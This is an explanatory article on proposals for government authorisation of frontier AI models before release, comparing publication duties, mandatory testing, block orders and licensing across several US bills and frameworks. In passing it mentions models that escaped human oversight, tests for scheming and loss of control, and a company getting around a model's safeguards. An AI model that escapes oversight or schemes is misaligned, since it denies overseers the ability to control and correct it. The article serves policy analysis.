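# Government authorisation of frontier AI models before release

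## What pre-release authorisation means and how the idea arose

Pre-release authorisation is a rule under which a developer may not release a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) model until a public authority has agreed. Governments already require similar permission for medicines, aircraft, power stations and banks. The proposal to do the same for AI entered American politics in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Since then, politicians and companies have proposed many schemes under the names of "approval", "licensing" and "testing", but these names don't reliably show whether a government could block a release. Some schemes would give it that power, while others would only let it test the model and write a report.

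### Models and releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its day. "General-purpose" means that the developer trained it on broad data and that people can use it for many tasks. A program that only predicts how toxic a molecule is would not count, even if it were dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes danger in its definition of a frontier model, which is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition says "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows what the model can do.

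Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, through a service such as a chatbot or by publishing the model itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines "deploy" similarly. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify or copy, unless the third party receives it mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

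Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model that it has not released. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" requires a third party, so the bill deals with internal use separately. It would require a large developer to publish a document explaining how it decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to deploy it. A rule that covers only release would not apply to a model used only inside the company, even if its engineers use it every day.

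A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Once others have copied them, the company can't withdraw the model the way it could switch off a chatbot, so a regulator achieves very little by withdrawing a licence after publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of a model already offered as a service can count as a change that requires a new risk assessment.

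### From publication to permission

The possible rules, in rough order of strength, are these.

| Rule | Who must act first | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | The developer publishes its safety plans and findings | The release goes ahead |
| Notification | The developer informs an authority | The release goes ahead |
| Voluntary review | The developer offers the model for testing, if it wishes | The release goes ahead |
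| Mandatory testing without a veto | The developer submits the model | The release goes ahead, perhaps after a deadline |
| Block order | The government finds grounds and issues an order, or asks a court for one | The release goes ahead |
| Licence for each release | The developer applies for permission | The model stays unreleased |
| Licence to train | The developer applies before training | Nobody may train the model |

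What happens when the government fails to act is a better guide to a proposal than its title. The last column shows that this outcome changes only once, between a block order and a licence. A government that is slow, short of staff or uninterested lets every model through in the rows down to the block order, and none from the licence onwards.

American states have so far favoured publication duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine sets of rules and commitments as they stood in June 2026 and found four duties in all of them: developers write a safety framework (a plan for finding and limiting severe risks), publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and take measures against those risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow this pattern. Stricter requirements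 have had less success. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and RAISE before they became law, although Illinois kept it in SB 315.

Under a notification rule, the developer tells an authority about a training run, a new model or an accident, and carries on without waiting for approval. RAISE, for example, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Voluntary review lets officials test the model, but the developer can decline. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models 30 days before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In a passage that the Center for American Progress quotes,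 the order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On the same day, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed mandatory testing without a veto. Developers would have to submit their most capable models, before public release, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement therefore constrains developers only as far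 as CAISI has the capacity to test. That seems right, and it means Congress could make the rule ineffective by cutting CAISI's budget, without amending the statute.

A block order gives government the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's scheme leaves out, but release is lawful until government issues one. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, set out a version of this approach eight days after OpenAI's document. Developers would test their models, engage an independent evaluator and publish the results. An agency would check this material for specified failings, such as an evaluator who lacked time or access, or a finding that a model still poses a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place. It could then pursue fines, a ban on further releases until the developer had corrected the fault or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic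 offers several optional checks on the agency, including making it sue for these remedies instead of imposing them and preventing it from acting on its own estimate of the risk.

Under a licensing system, the developer applies, shows that the model meets the standard, and waits for approval before release. Delay hurts the applicant, and an agency with doubts about a model can keep it off the market by not answering. Drafters can limit this power with a clause that treats silence as consent after a fixed number of days. A licence with such a clause works much like a block order with a waiting period.

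It is not always clear whether a proposal requires developers to obtain approval or only to undergo testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as barring deployment until a model meets the bill's safety criteria. In the copy of the text on Congress.wiki, however, the ban applies to developers who do not take part in a federal evaluation programme, rather than to those whose models fail the evaluation. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation.

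A licence to train applies the same default before the model exists. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has rules and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026) describes the result as a permitting system in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. If Congress passed such a law but never set up the agency, the pause would continue.

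### Deciding which models the law covers

Lawmakers also have to say which models fall under the rule. They often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. Anthropic's framework sets it at 10²⁵. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so the test would work even if they needed a licence before training a model.

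Compute is only a proxy for a model's ability, and the amount needed for a given ability changes. Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers can also reach the state of the art through better data and new algorithms, and Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. If it does, the FRONTIER Act would adapt badly, because the official in charge could raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The European Union's rules partly address this problem. Their thresholds are lower than the American ones, CSIS reports, and regulators can designate a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk.

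Some laws and proposals add a test of the developer's size. Anthropic's proposal would cover a company above its compute threshold only if the company earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, over 36 months, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, would assess developers in a higher tier, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

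Accountants can check figures like these, and the thresholds exempt small firms, but a company's accounts don't measure what its model can do. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a large developer only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that had raised and spent $5 billion while selling almost nothing would not qualify. It would qualify under Anthropic's version, which requires meeting only one of the two.

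Measured capability is the most direct test. Altman told senators in 2023 that a law could set its threshold by computing power but that capability thresholds would be better (The Washington Times, 2023). He was reluctant to say which capabilities he meant when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. Three years later, Khan still found no agreed method for measuring a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and none for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

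Someone also has to evaluate a model to learn whether the law requires an evaluation, and when the licence is for training, there is no model yet to evaluate. This is probably why compute remains the first filter even in proposals by people who would prefer another measure. The Sanders–Casar bill would leave the whole question to the new department, which, according to Wilkins, could define "advanced" AI as it saw fit and revise the definition as the technology changed.

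### The proposals of 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called his request for a licensing regime the centrepiece of the testimony. He proposed that a new body should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to withdraw the licence later. He did not make clear what counted as an "effort". Elsewhere in the hearing, he spoke of licensing and testing for both the "development and release" of models, which covers two different rules, one that applies before training and one after it.

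Anderljung and colleagues, writing after the hearing, distinguished between these. The paper's 24 authors worked at universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note in the paper, not every author endorses every claim. They base their case for regulation on three features of frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread fast. They argue that licensing is a way to act before a breach, whereas penalties come afterwards.

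The deployment licence is modelled on the licensing of medicines. A developer would need it before offering a new frontier model widely, and would have to show that the model met a set of safety standards to obtain and keep it. The development licence would come earlier, and might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought that a deployment licence alone might be inadequate, because a model can be stolen or leaked before its release. Companies also use models internally and try them out on paid testers before release, so development and deployment overlap. Some developers may never intend to release a model, since they can use it to produce intellectual property and distribute that instead. Anderljung and colleagues found precedents for control at the development stage in the special certificates that the United States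 requires for experimental aircraft, and in its registration scheme for people who hold dangerous pathogens and toxins.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) argues that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. It cautions that applying licensing to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also raises concerns that rules could become fixed too early, that regulators may know less than the companies they supervise, and that regulation can favour established firms. A footnote adds that a government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out.

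The first detailed proposal from the Senate leaned towards licensing the company rather than each model. In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, issued a "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licences would depend on the company's programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

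However, nothing in the outline requires the body to approve each model, so a company with a licence could apparently release its next one on its own judgement. This is much weaker than the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues had described, although both were called licensing.

Policy moved away from licensing in 2025. The Trump administration began removing AI rules that it considered a burden, and Altman, back before the Senate in May, asked for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Policy moved back towards licensing in 2026, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models.

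## The case for requiring a licence before each release

Supporters of a licence for each release want the developer to show that a model is safe before anyone outside the company can use it. A block order would leave this work to the government. In *Certified Safe* (2024), the fullest academic design for a licensing system, the regulator bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate the model's safety. On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence for each release.

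### Why the developer should have to prove safety

A developer knows far more about its model than anyone else. It holds the weights and training records, employs the engineers, and has often used the model inside the company before release. *Certified Safe* lists this gap among the reasons to favour approval. Under a block order, the gap helps the company, because a worrying test result can't stop a release if the government never sees it. Licensing makes the gap a disadvantage, since the regulator can refuse an application that lacks evidence. A developer could still choose tests that make its model look good, so the argument works only if the regulator decides what the developer has to prove.

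*Certified Safe* recounts the disaster that led Congress, in 1938, to require firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze, and the company had sent 633 crates around the country. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug, but more than 100 people had died by the time they had recovered the remaining 234 gallons.

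*Certified Safe* likens AI developers in 2024 to the drug makers of the 1930s, because any test they ran before release was voluntary. The comparison is weaker now that laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to assess their models' risks, although SB 53 doesn't make a good result a condition of release. The dangers also differ in how easy they are to test for. A laboratory could find diethylene glycol with a routine test, but Massengill had no duty to run one. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

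The harm from a released model may also be impossible to undo. The FDA could collect the bottles that nobody had drunk, but no agency can collect the copies of an open-weight model. A model that runs as a service is easier to stop. In June 2026, for example, a government directive led to the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. But switching off a model doesn't recover the data that an attacker has already stolen with its help, or delete the instructions that a user has already saved.

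Most of the harms that supporters fear have not yet occurred. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank, lists bioweapons and sophisticated cyberattacks among them. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), he concedes that the catastrophic effects were still theoretical in August 2026, but says the capabilities were already real, especially in cyberattacks.

A rough calculation shows why supporters would act on such uncertain dangers. Suppose the public loses an amount D when a useful model arrives a month late, and an amount L in a catastrophe. A month's review is worthwhile if the probability that it prevents the catastrophe is greater than D/L. If L is 10,000 times D, the threshold is one in 10,000. An official who had to prove in court that a model was dangerous could hardly win on such odds, but wouldn't need to prove this if the developer had to show that the model was safe.

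The calculation also shows how the case could fail. The benefit depends on the probability that the review prevents the harm, which is lower than the probability that the model is dangerous. A review that misses nine dangerous models in ten brings a tenth of the benefit of one that catches them all, and the loss from a year's delay is twelve times the loss from a month's. Someone could therefore accept that a catastrophe would be vastly worse than a delay and still reject a licence because they expect the regulator to be slow and to miss most dangerous models.

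Competition is another reason to require a licence. According to *Certified Safe*, large-scale harm is more likely because intense competition leads companies to skimp on safety, the rewards go to a few while the risks fall on everyone, and corporate governance does little to correct this. A company that holds a model back for three more months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, and a less careful rival may take its customers. If every company has to wait for approval, caution no longer puts one of them at a disadvantage. This argument holds only among companies that the law covers, so it has little bearing on a rival abroad that sells elsewhere.

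Voluntary review can't solve this problem because, as Sexton points out, a laboratory can withdraw from it at any time. Schiff (2026) points to the past decade, in which Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, and argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that unenforceable voluntary commitments "will not cut it".

Many people want binding safety rules for AI without wanting a licence. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate's leaders together with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and other organisations (ARI, 2026). They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for compulsory independent audits, citing incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. They did not ask Congress to require permission for each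 release. A government can write binding rules and punish companies that break them without approving every product. Someone who also wants a licence has to believe that punishment would come too late.

Supporters reply that the United States already takes this view of other dangerous products. Sexton names cars, medicines and nuclear energy. Medicines and nuclear power stations do need permission, but cars are a bad example because American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator tests some of them later and can order recalls. This system is close to what ARI asked for. Congress has chosen not to require approval of each model even though cars kill many people, perhaps because a faulty car harms a limited number of people before a recall. The comparison with medicines and reactors therefore depends on the earlier claim that a dangerous AI model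 could do great damage before anyone could respond.

### How "Certified Safe" would license a model

*Certified Safe* gives four reasons why approval would suit frontier AI. Companies develop models in a fairly standard sequence of steps, so a regulator can attach a check to each one. There are few models to regulate, because dangerous abilities require a large investment. Approval reduces the gap in knowledge between companies and the public. Finally, models need protection from theft throughout development for national security reasons, and a regulator can require this only if it is involved before the model is finished.

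The claim that there are few models has held up least well. In 2024 the most capable models cost over a hundred million dollars to train, and *Certified Safe* expected a single training run to cost a billion by 2027. These costs limit the number of companies more than the number of releases. By August 2026 Sexton was describing an industry that releases frontier models on a timescale of months, so even a handful of developers could send a regulator a steady stream of applications.

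The process itself follows the one by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. It starts with a plan. If a developer intends to train a model with more computation than a large threshold, the model enters the certification process, and the developer may not begin training without a Training Authorization. To get one, it has to settle four things with the regulator:

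- the details of the model;
- a timeline for training;
- estimates of how the model's abilities will grow along the way;
- safety and security measures, which the regulator verifies.

The regulator can compare the estimates of ability with the model's actual abilities. *Certified Safe* recommends measuring these at checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. If the measurements match the forecast, the developer probably understands what it is building. If a checkpoint can do something the developer expected only much later, or not at all, the regulator learns this while the model is still unfinished and inside the company.

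During training, the regulator monitors the developer's work and writes a Certification Basis, which lists each requirement the model must meet before the developer may legally deploy it. Meanwhile, the developer writes a certification plan, which proposes experiments to show that the model meets each requirement. For example, the regulator might require that the model give no substantial help to an amateur trying to grow a dangerous virus. The developer might then propose a trial in which some amateurs plan the work with the model and others with only a search engine. Experts would mark the plans without knowing which amateurs had used the model.

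The experiments take place after training. *Certified Safe* calls this stage "compliance showing and finding", a phrase from aviation, where the applicant shows that it has met a requirement and the regulator decides whether it has. The regulator therefore mainly sets the requirements and checks the results, and needn't invent and run every test itself. This saves public money and uses the developer's knowledge of its own model, but much of the evidence then comes from a company that wants to pass.

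If the model satisfies the Certification Basis, the developer receives a deployment card and instructions for continued safety. The card lists the conditions for deploying the model, and the instructions list the safety and security measures the developer must maintain afterwards. For instance, a card could allow a monitored service but forbid publishing the weights.

The regulator would refuse a licence on the ground that the model has not met the Certification Basis, the agreed list of requirements. This would reassure a developer, because it would know the requirements before training ends, and a regulator with a vague worry about the finished model would presumably have to tie it to one of them. Relying on the list is a weakness if the model has an ability that nobody thought to include, and *Certified Safe* warns that abilities can emerge in sudden and unpredictable jumps. The regulator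 would therefore need the right to add requirements late, and the more freely it could use that right, the less the list would protect the developer.

After release, the regulator can enforce the specific conditions on the card. In aviation, the FAA can also amend, suspend or revoke a certificate when it learns of a danger. A similar power over AI would be of little use once the developer had published the model's weights, so the regulator would have reason to demand much stronger evidence before permitting publication.

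### The design's own doubts

*Certified Safe* is frank about what could go wrong, and devotes a long chapter to it. It names five major challenges:

1. Developers could deploy a model without permission, for instance by using it internally.
2. The regulator has to write a list of requirements that is specific enough to test and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready.
3. Someone has to devise reliable experiments for each requirement.
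4. A compute threshold may do a poor job of filtering out safe models, which would then go through the whole process for nothing.
5. The process has to cost developers little enough to preserve American innovation.

The list of requirements and the experiments matter most, because the decision to grant a licence depends on them. The FAA can write a certification basis for an airliner because engineers have spent decades learning how airliners fail. They know that wings can crack and that birds can be sucked into engines, and they have agreed tests for both. A frontier model has no fixed set of uses, and how it might cause a catastrophe is partly guesswork. Khan found in 2026 that there was still no agreed method for measuring a model's most dangerous abilities, which suggests that two years of work had not removed the difficulty.

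A compute threshold low enough to catch efficiently trained models also catches harmless ones, which wastes the developers' and the regulator's time. *Certified Safe* proposes more research into better filters, so that they are ready by the time a licensing system starts.

The paper's recommendations imply that the United States was far from being able to run such a system. Three are urgent: agencies, companies and researchers should improve their evaluation techniques, policymakers should begin to specify when a model is ready for deployment, and researchers should find better ways to track and detect the use of large amounts of computing power. Without tracking, a developer could train a model in secret and never apply for a licence. Four more are slightly less urgent but must also be in place before approval begins. They cover the cost of compliance, protection for whistleblowers, the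 filter for choosing which models need approval, and security within the regulator, which would hold the trade secrets of every leading company.

*Certified Safe* offers a design for a licence and a list of things to do before introducing one. One can read this as an argument for delaying the requirement, since a regulator that can't say what it is testing for has no good basis for granting or refusing permission. Supporters of a licence can answer that if nobody can yet specify what would make a powerful model safe, the developer has no good basis for releasing it either.

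### The MONITOR Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Schiff's MONITOR bill as a full licensing regime for advanced models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluation system, and independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that the FRONTIER Act would also use, would carry out the assessments. FRONTIER and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government block dangerous models, but of the three bills only MONITOR would make approval a general condition of release.

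The bill does not preempt stronger state laws, so a developer with federal approval could still face further requirements in California or New York. Schiff wrote in September that federal legislation should not "bypass important state laws", lock in monopolies or hand out broad exemptions. In the same piece, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them at every company, including any that would not agree. Schiff also wanted companies to pace new developments safely, which goes beyond checking each model when it is ready for release.

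Schiff's office presented the bill as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development" in a release that Targeted News Service carried on the day the bill was introduced. Hashim and colleagues do not report the bill's threshold for covered models, safety standard, deadlines, appeals or penalties. Those terms will determine how strict the licence is in practice. If the standard is loose, the new regulator might approve almost everything. Without a quick way for developers to appeal, one doubtful assessment could keep a safe model off the market for months.

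Using IVOs separates the body that examines a model from the authority that decides whether it may be released. Sexton argues that IVOs, as private companies, might work faster than an agency and could shield decisions from political pressure. Sexton also warns that the laboratories pay them, and that a badly designed system could turn them into rubber stamps. IVOs would also find it harder than a government agency to get classified information, which may matter a great deal in judging whether a model could help to build a weapon.

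A licence makes the problem of payment worse in one respect. A lenient assessor's report would be misleading under a publication duty too, but under a licence it also helps the developer obtain a permit, which customers may reasonably take as proof that the model is safe. A regulator that relied on the report would lend the government's authority to the assessor's mistakes. To avoid this, the regulator would need enough experts of its own to question favourable reports, which would use up some of the savings that made private assessors attractive.

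Hashim and colleagues think the bill would also, in effect, formalise what the Trump administration was already doing in late 2026. If so, Congress was mainly deciding whether approval would be governed by statute or left to the discretion of the White House, rather than whether to have approval at all. Republican support was limited, however. MONITOR had none when it was introduced, while SAFE had one Republican among its sponsors.

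### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Third Way's proposal

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would forbid release only by developers who do not take part in federal testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to start a testing programme. Any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of the model's architecture. The bill expressly treats open-source release as deployment.

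The department would try to break the model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those it expected attackers to use. It would bring in outside assessors where feasible. The tests would estimate how likely the model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming by the model, and serious damage to civil liberties or competition. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

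The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so an alarming report would not stop a release. Hawley said the aim was to let Congress and the public "be better informed about potential risks", and the rest of the bill fits that description. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results. The plan would include proposals for standards, certification and licensing, and would have to consider nationalisation if the tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely to arise. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

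The bill is best understood as preparation for a licence. Its daily fine helps close the gap in knowledge by giving developers a strong reason to share what they know, and the bill leaves the harder question of what counts as safe until officials have seen some results. This order makes sense given the doubts in *Certified Safe* about whether anyone could write the requirements. But it also means that a dangerous model could lawfully go on sale during the years the government spent learning how dangerous such models were. The 10²⁶ threshold might also adapt slowly to cheaper training, since only Congress could approve a change.

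Third Way's proposal of August 2026 adds a consequence for failing a review. Sexton wants a compulsory review of each frontier model, and a model that fails should not reach the public. Much of the argument concerns the suspension of Fable 5 in June. By Sexton's account, the government acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic evaluation had shown Fable 5 to be riskier than other models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similar in ability, was not suspended. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed.

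Sexton concludes that the White House already decides which models Americans can use, and that a statutory review would at least make the decisions predictable and even-handed. A developer might accept this argument for a licence, because a company can plan around a known procedure more easily than around an official's phone call. But Sexton acknowledges that if Congress gives the executive branch authority over releases, a future administration could use it for purposes other than safety. A statute that required published reasons and independent assessors would make that harder, though it would also make a politically motivated refusal look more respectable than an improvised order does.

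The proposal leaves open who would conduct the review. CAISI could do it directly, with good access to classified information, or IVOs could do it under government licence. Either way, CAISI would need more than its $15 million budget, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year. Sexton also faults the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to judge, before a model is released, whether to block it.

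The four designs differ most in what a developer must have in hand before it can release a model.

| Design | Who examines the model | What the developer needs before release | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The developer runs agreed experiments and the regulator checks them | A deployment card | No card, so no release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | No approval, so no release |
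| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy, with outside assessors where feasible | Compliance with the testing programme | A risk report to the developer |
| Third Way | CAISI or independent verification organisations | A passed review | No release |

### How safe is safe enough

Anyone who must prove that a model is safe will ask what would count as proof. Sexton's memo gives three different standards. The first is that review should ensure that models "cannot be used to cause catastrophic harm", which seems to allow no risk at all. The second is that CAISI would catch models that "pose unacceptably high risks", which implies that some risk is acceptable. The third is that review should verify that the safeguards are sufficient. These standards could lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Fable 5 had gone through safety evaluations before another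 company found a way around its safeguards. It would fail the strictest standard, as would probably every capable model on the market, but it might well pass the other two.

Aviation has a much clearer safety standard than AI. Under FAA guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, or roughly a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. Engineers can work towards that figure because they know how often parts fail and can calculate the risk from combined failures. Nobody can calculate the chance that one of several hundred million users will find a new way to misuse a model. A regulator could set a numerical limit, but it would have no sound method for deciding whether a model had met it.

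Alternatively, the regulator could ask how much more harm someone could do with the new model than with existing models, textbooks and search engines. Testers can at least try to measure this, as in the invented trial with the virus. But each approval raises the baseline, which makes the next model look like a smaller step. A series of small steps could end at a model that the regulator would never have approved had it come first. A single open-weight release abroad could also immediately lower the standard for everyone.

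*Certified Safe* proposes a list of specific requirements, each with its own experiment, so the regulator doesn't have to put one number on the whole risk. But it leaves open what is safe enough for each requirement. If amateurs in the virus trial do 10% better with the model than without it, someone still has to decide whether the developer has passed. That depends on how many people might try, how much damage one success would do and how much good the model would do for everyone else. These are partly political judgements, and a statute that requires only that a model be "safe" leaves them to officials.

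Sexton's memo accepts that a finding of safety "is an assessment, not a scientific fact", and so wants oversight to continue after release. This lowers the stakes of the first decision for a hosted model, because the regulator can correct a mistake. But developers change their models often, and Sexton does not say which changes would need a new permission. If every update needs one, the regulator will soon have more applications than it can handle, but if none does, a developer could get approval for a modest model and then improve it.

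### What happens when a deadline passes

The FDA's history shows why it matters whether a missed deadline counts as approval. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the agency objected within 60 days. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress changed the law in 1962. It gave the FDA 180 days, required proof that drugs were effective as well as safe, and barred sales until the agency approved the drug. *Certified Safe* presents the 60-day deadline as one of the flaws that left the public unprotected.

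A slow regulator also does harm. Sexton notes that FDA approval can take years, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A frontier model that waited that long would be obsolete. If reviews regularly took longer than the few months between one model and the next, a licence requirement would amount to a ban on the newest models, even if legislators had never voted for a ban.

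The Hawley–Blumenthal bill appears to avoid this by making release depend on the developer's conduct. A company that had supplied all the material the Department of Energy asked for would apparently comply, even if the department had not finished its tests. That protects developers from a slow agency, but it also allows a model to reach the public before anyone has read the results.

Third Way's list of principles includes tiered release, which could offer a compromise when the regulator misses a deadline, though Sexton does not present it as an answer to that problem. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first. If the deadline passed, the law could let the developer release the model to the next tier, instead of to everybody or nobody. The regulator would gain time and some evidence from real use, and the company would gain some customers. This would help little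 with open weights, because a single copy leaked from the first tier would put the model beyond control.

Sexton also wants any decision to block or release a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. Putting a time limit on refusals would partly undo the licence. If a refusal expired after, say, six months and the model could then go on sale, officials would need grounds to renew the refusal, which would shift the burden of proof from the developer back to the government. A law could prevent this by requiring the developer to apply again when the refusal expired and keeping the model unreleased in the meantime. But Sexton rejects giving the government a "standing veto" over which models reach the market, and a refusal that lasted until the developer proved its case would be hard to distinguish from one.

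## The case for mandatory testing with a power to block

Many people want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model without making every other model wait. They would keep release lawful by default, have outsiders test the most capable models, and let the government step in if the tests reveal a serious danger. The FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act take this approach, as did the senators who negotiated over a separate bill in the summer and autumn of 2026. Anthropic drafted a version that gives the government less room to act. OpenAI's framework includes the testing but not the power to block.

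### Why most models shouldn't have to wait

The most obvious reason to prefer a power to block over a licence is speed. Suppose developers release 50 frontier models in a year, one of them is dangerous, and a review takes a month. A licence would delay 49 harmless models by a month each in order to hold back the dangerous one. A block order would avoid those delays, but it works only if the government hears about the dangerous model in time, and it achieves little once the developer has published the weights. The benefit therefore depends on how early somebody competent tests the model and tells the government.

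Standards are also easier to write for blocking releases than for granting licences. Licensing requires a regulator to define a safe model in advance, which *Certified Safe* counted among the main difficulties of its own design, while blocking only requires it to recognise a particular danger. An agency that could never write a complete list of requirements might still recognise that it should block a model that can break into hospital networks. Testers can also change their methods as models change, without waiting for anyone to amend a list of requirements.

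An official who dislikes a company can hurt it under a licensing system by leaving its application unanswered, whereas a block order requires the official to act and give reasons, which someone can challenge. This appeals to people who distrust whichever administration is in power, and they can cite the unexplained suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 as a good example. The drawback is that a timid official who does nothing lets the model through.

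Finally, many of the people who can test a frontier model work for private companies and research groups, and a law can let the government use their skills without hiring them. Khan doubts that this is the best route. OpenAI's framework assumes that a market of private assessors will grow from nothing, and Khan thinks that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. This objection is fair while the industry stays so small, but it assumes that the government can recruit the assessors.

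### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft in June 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts it at 269 pages, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy and international standards among the draft's other subjects. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities was a reason to support it.

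Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to House committees on 23 July. The sponsors had by then narrowed the clause on state laws. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases, this change won over Public Knowledge, a public-interest group that had opposed the June draft because it would have barred states from making even light rules on transparency and evaluation.

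The bill licenses the organisations that test AI models, rather than the models themselves. A private body that wants to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) must send the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests and how it will keep them up to date. A new official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the fault, had recommended an adequate remedy and can show that the developer ignored it.

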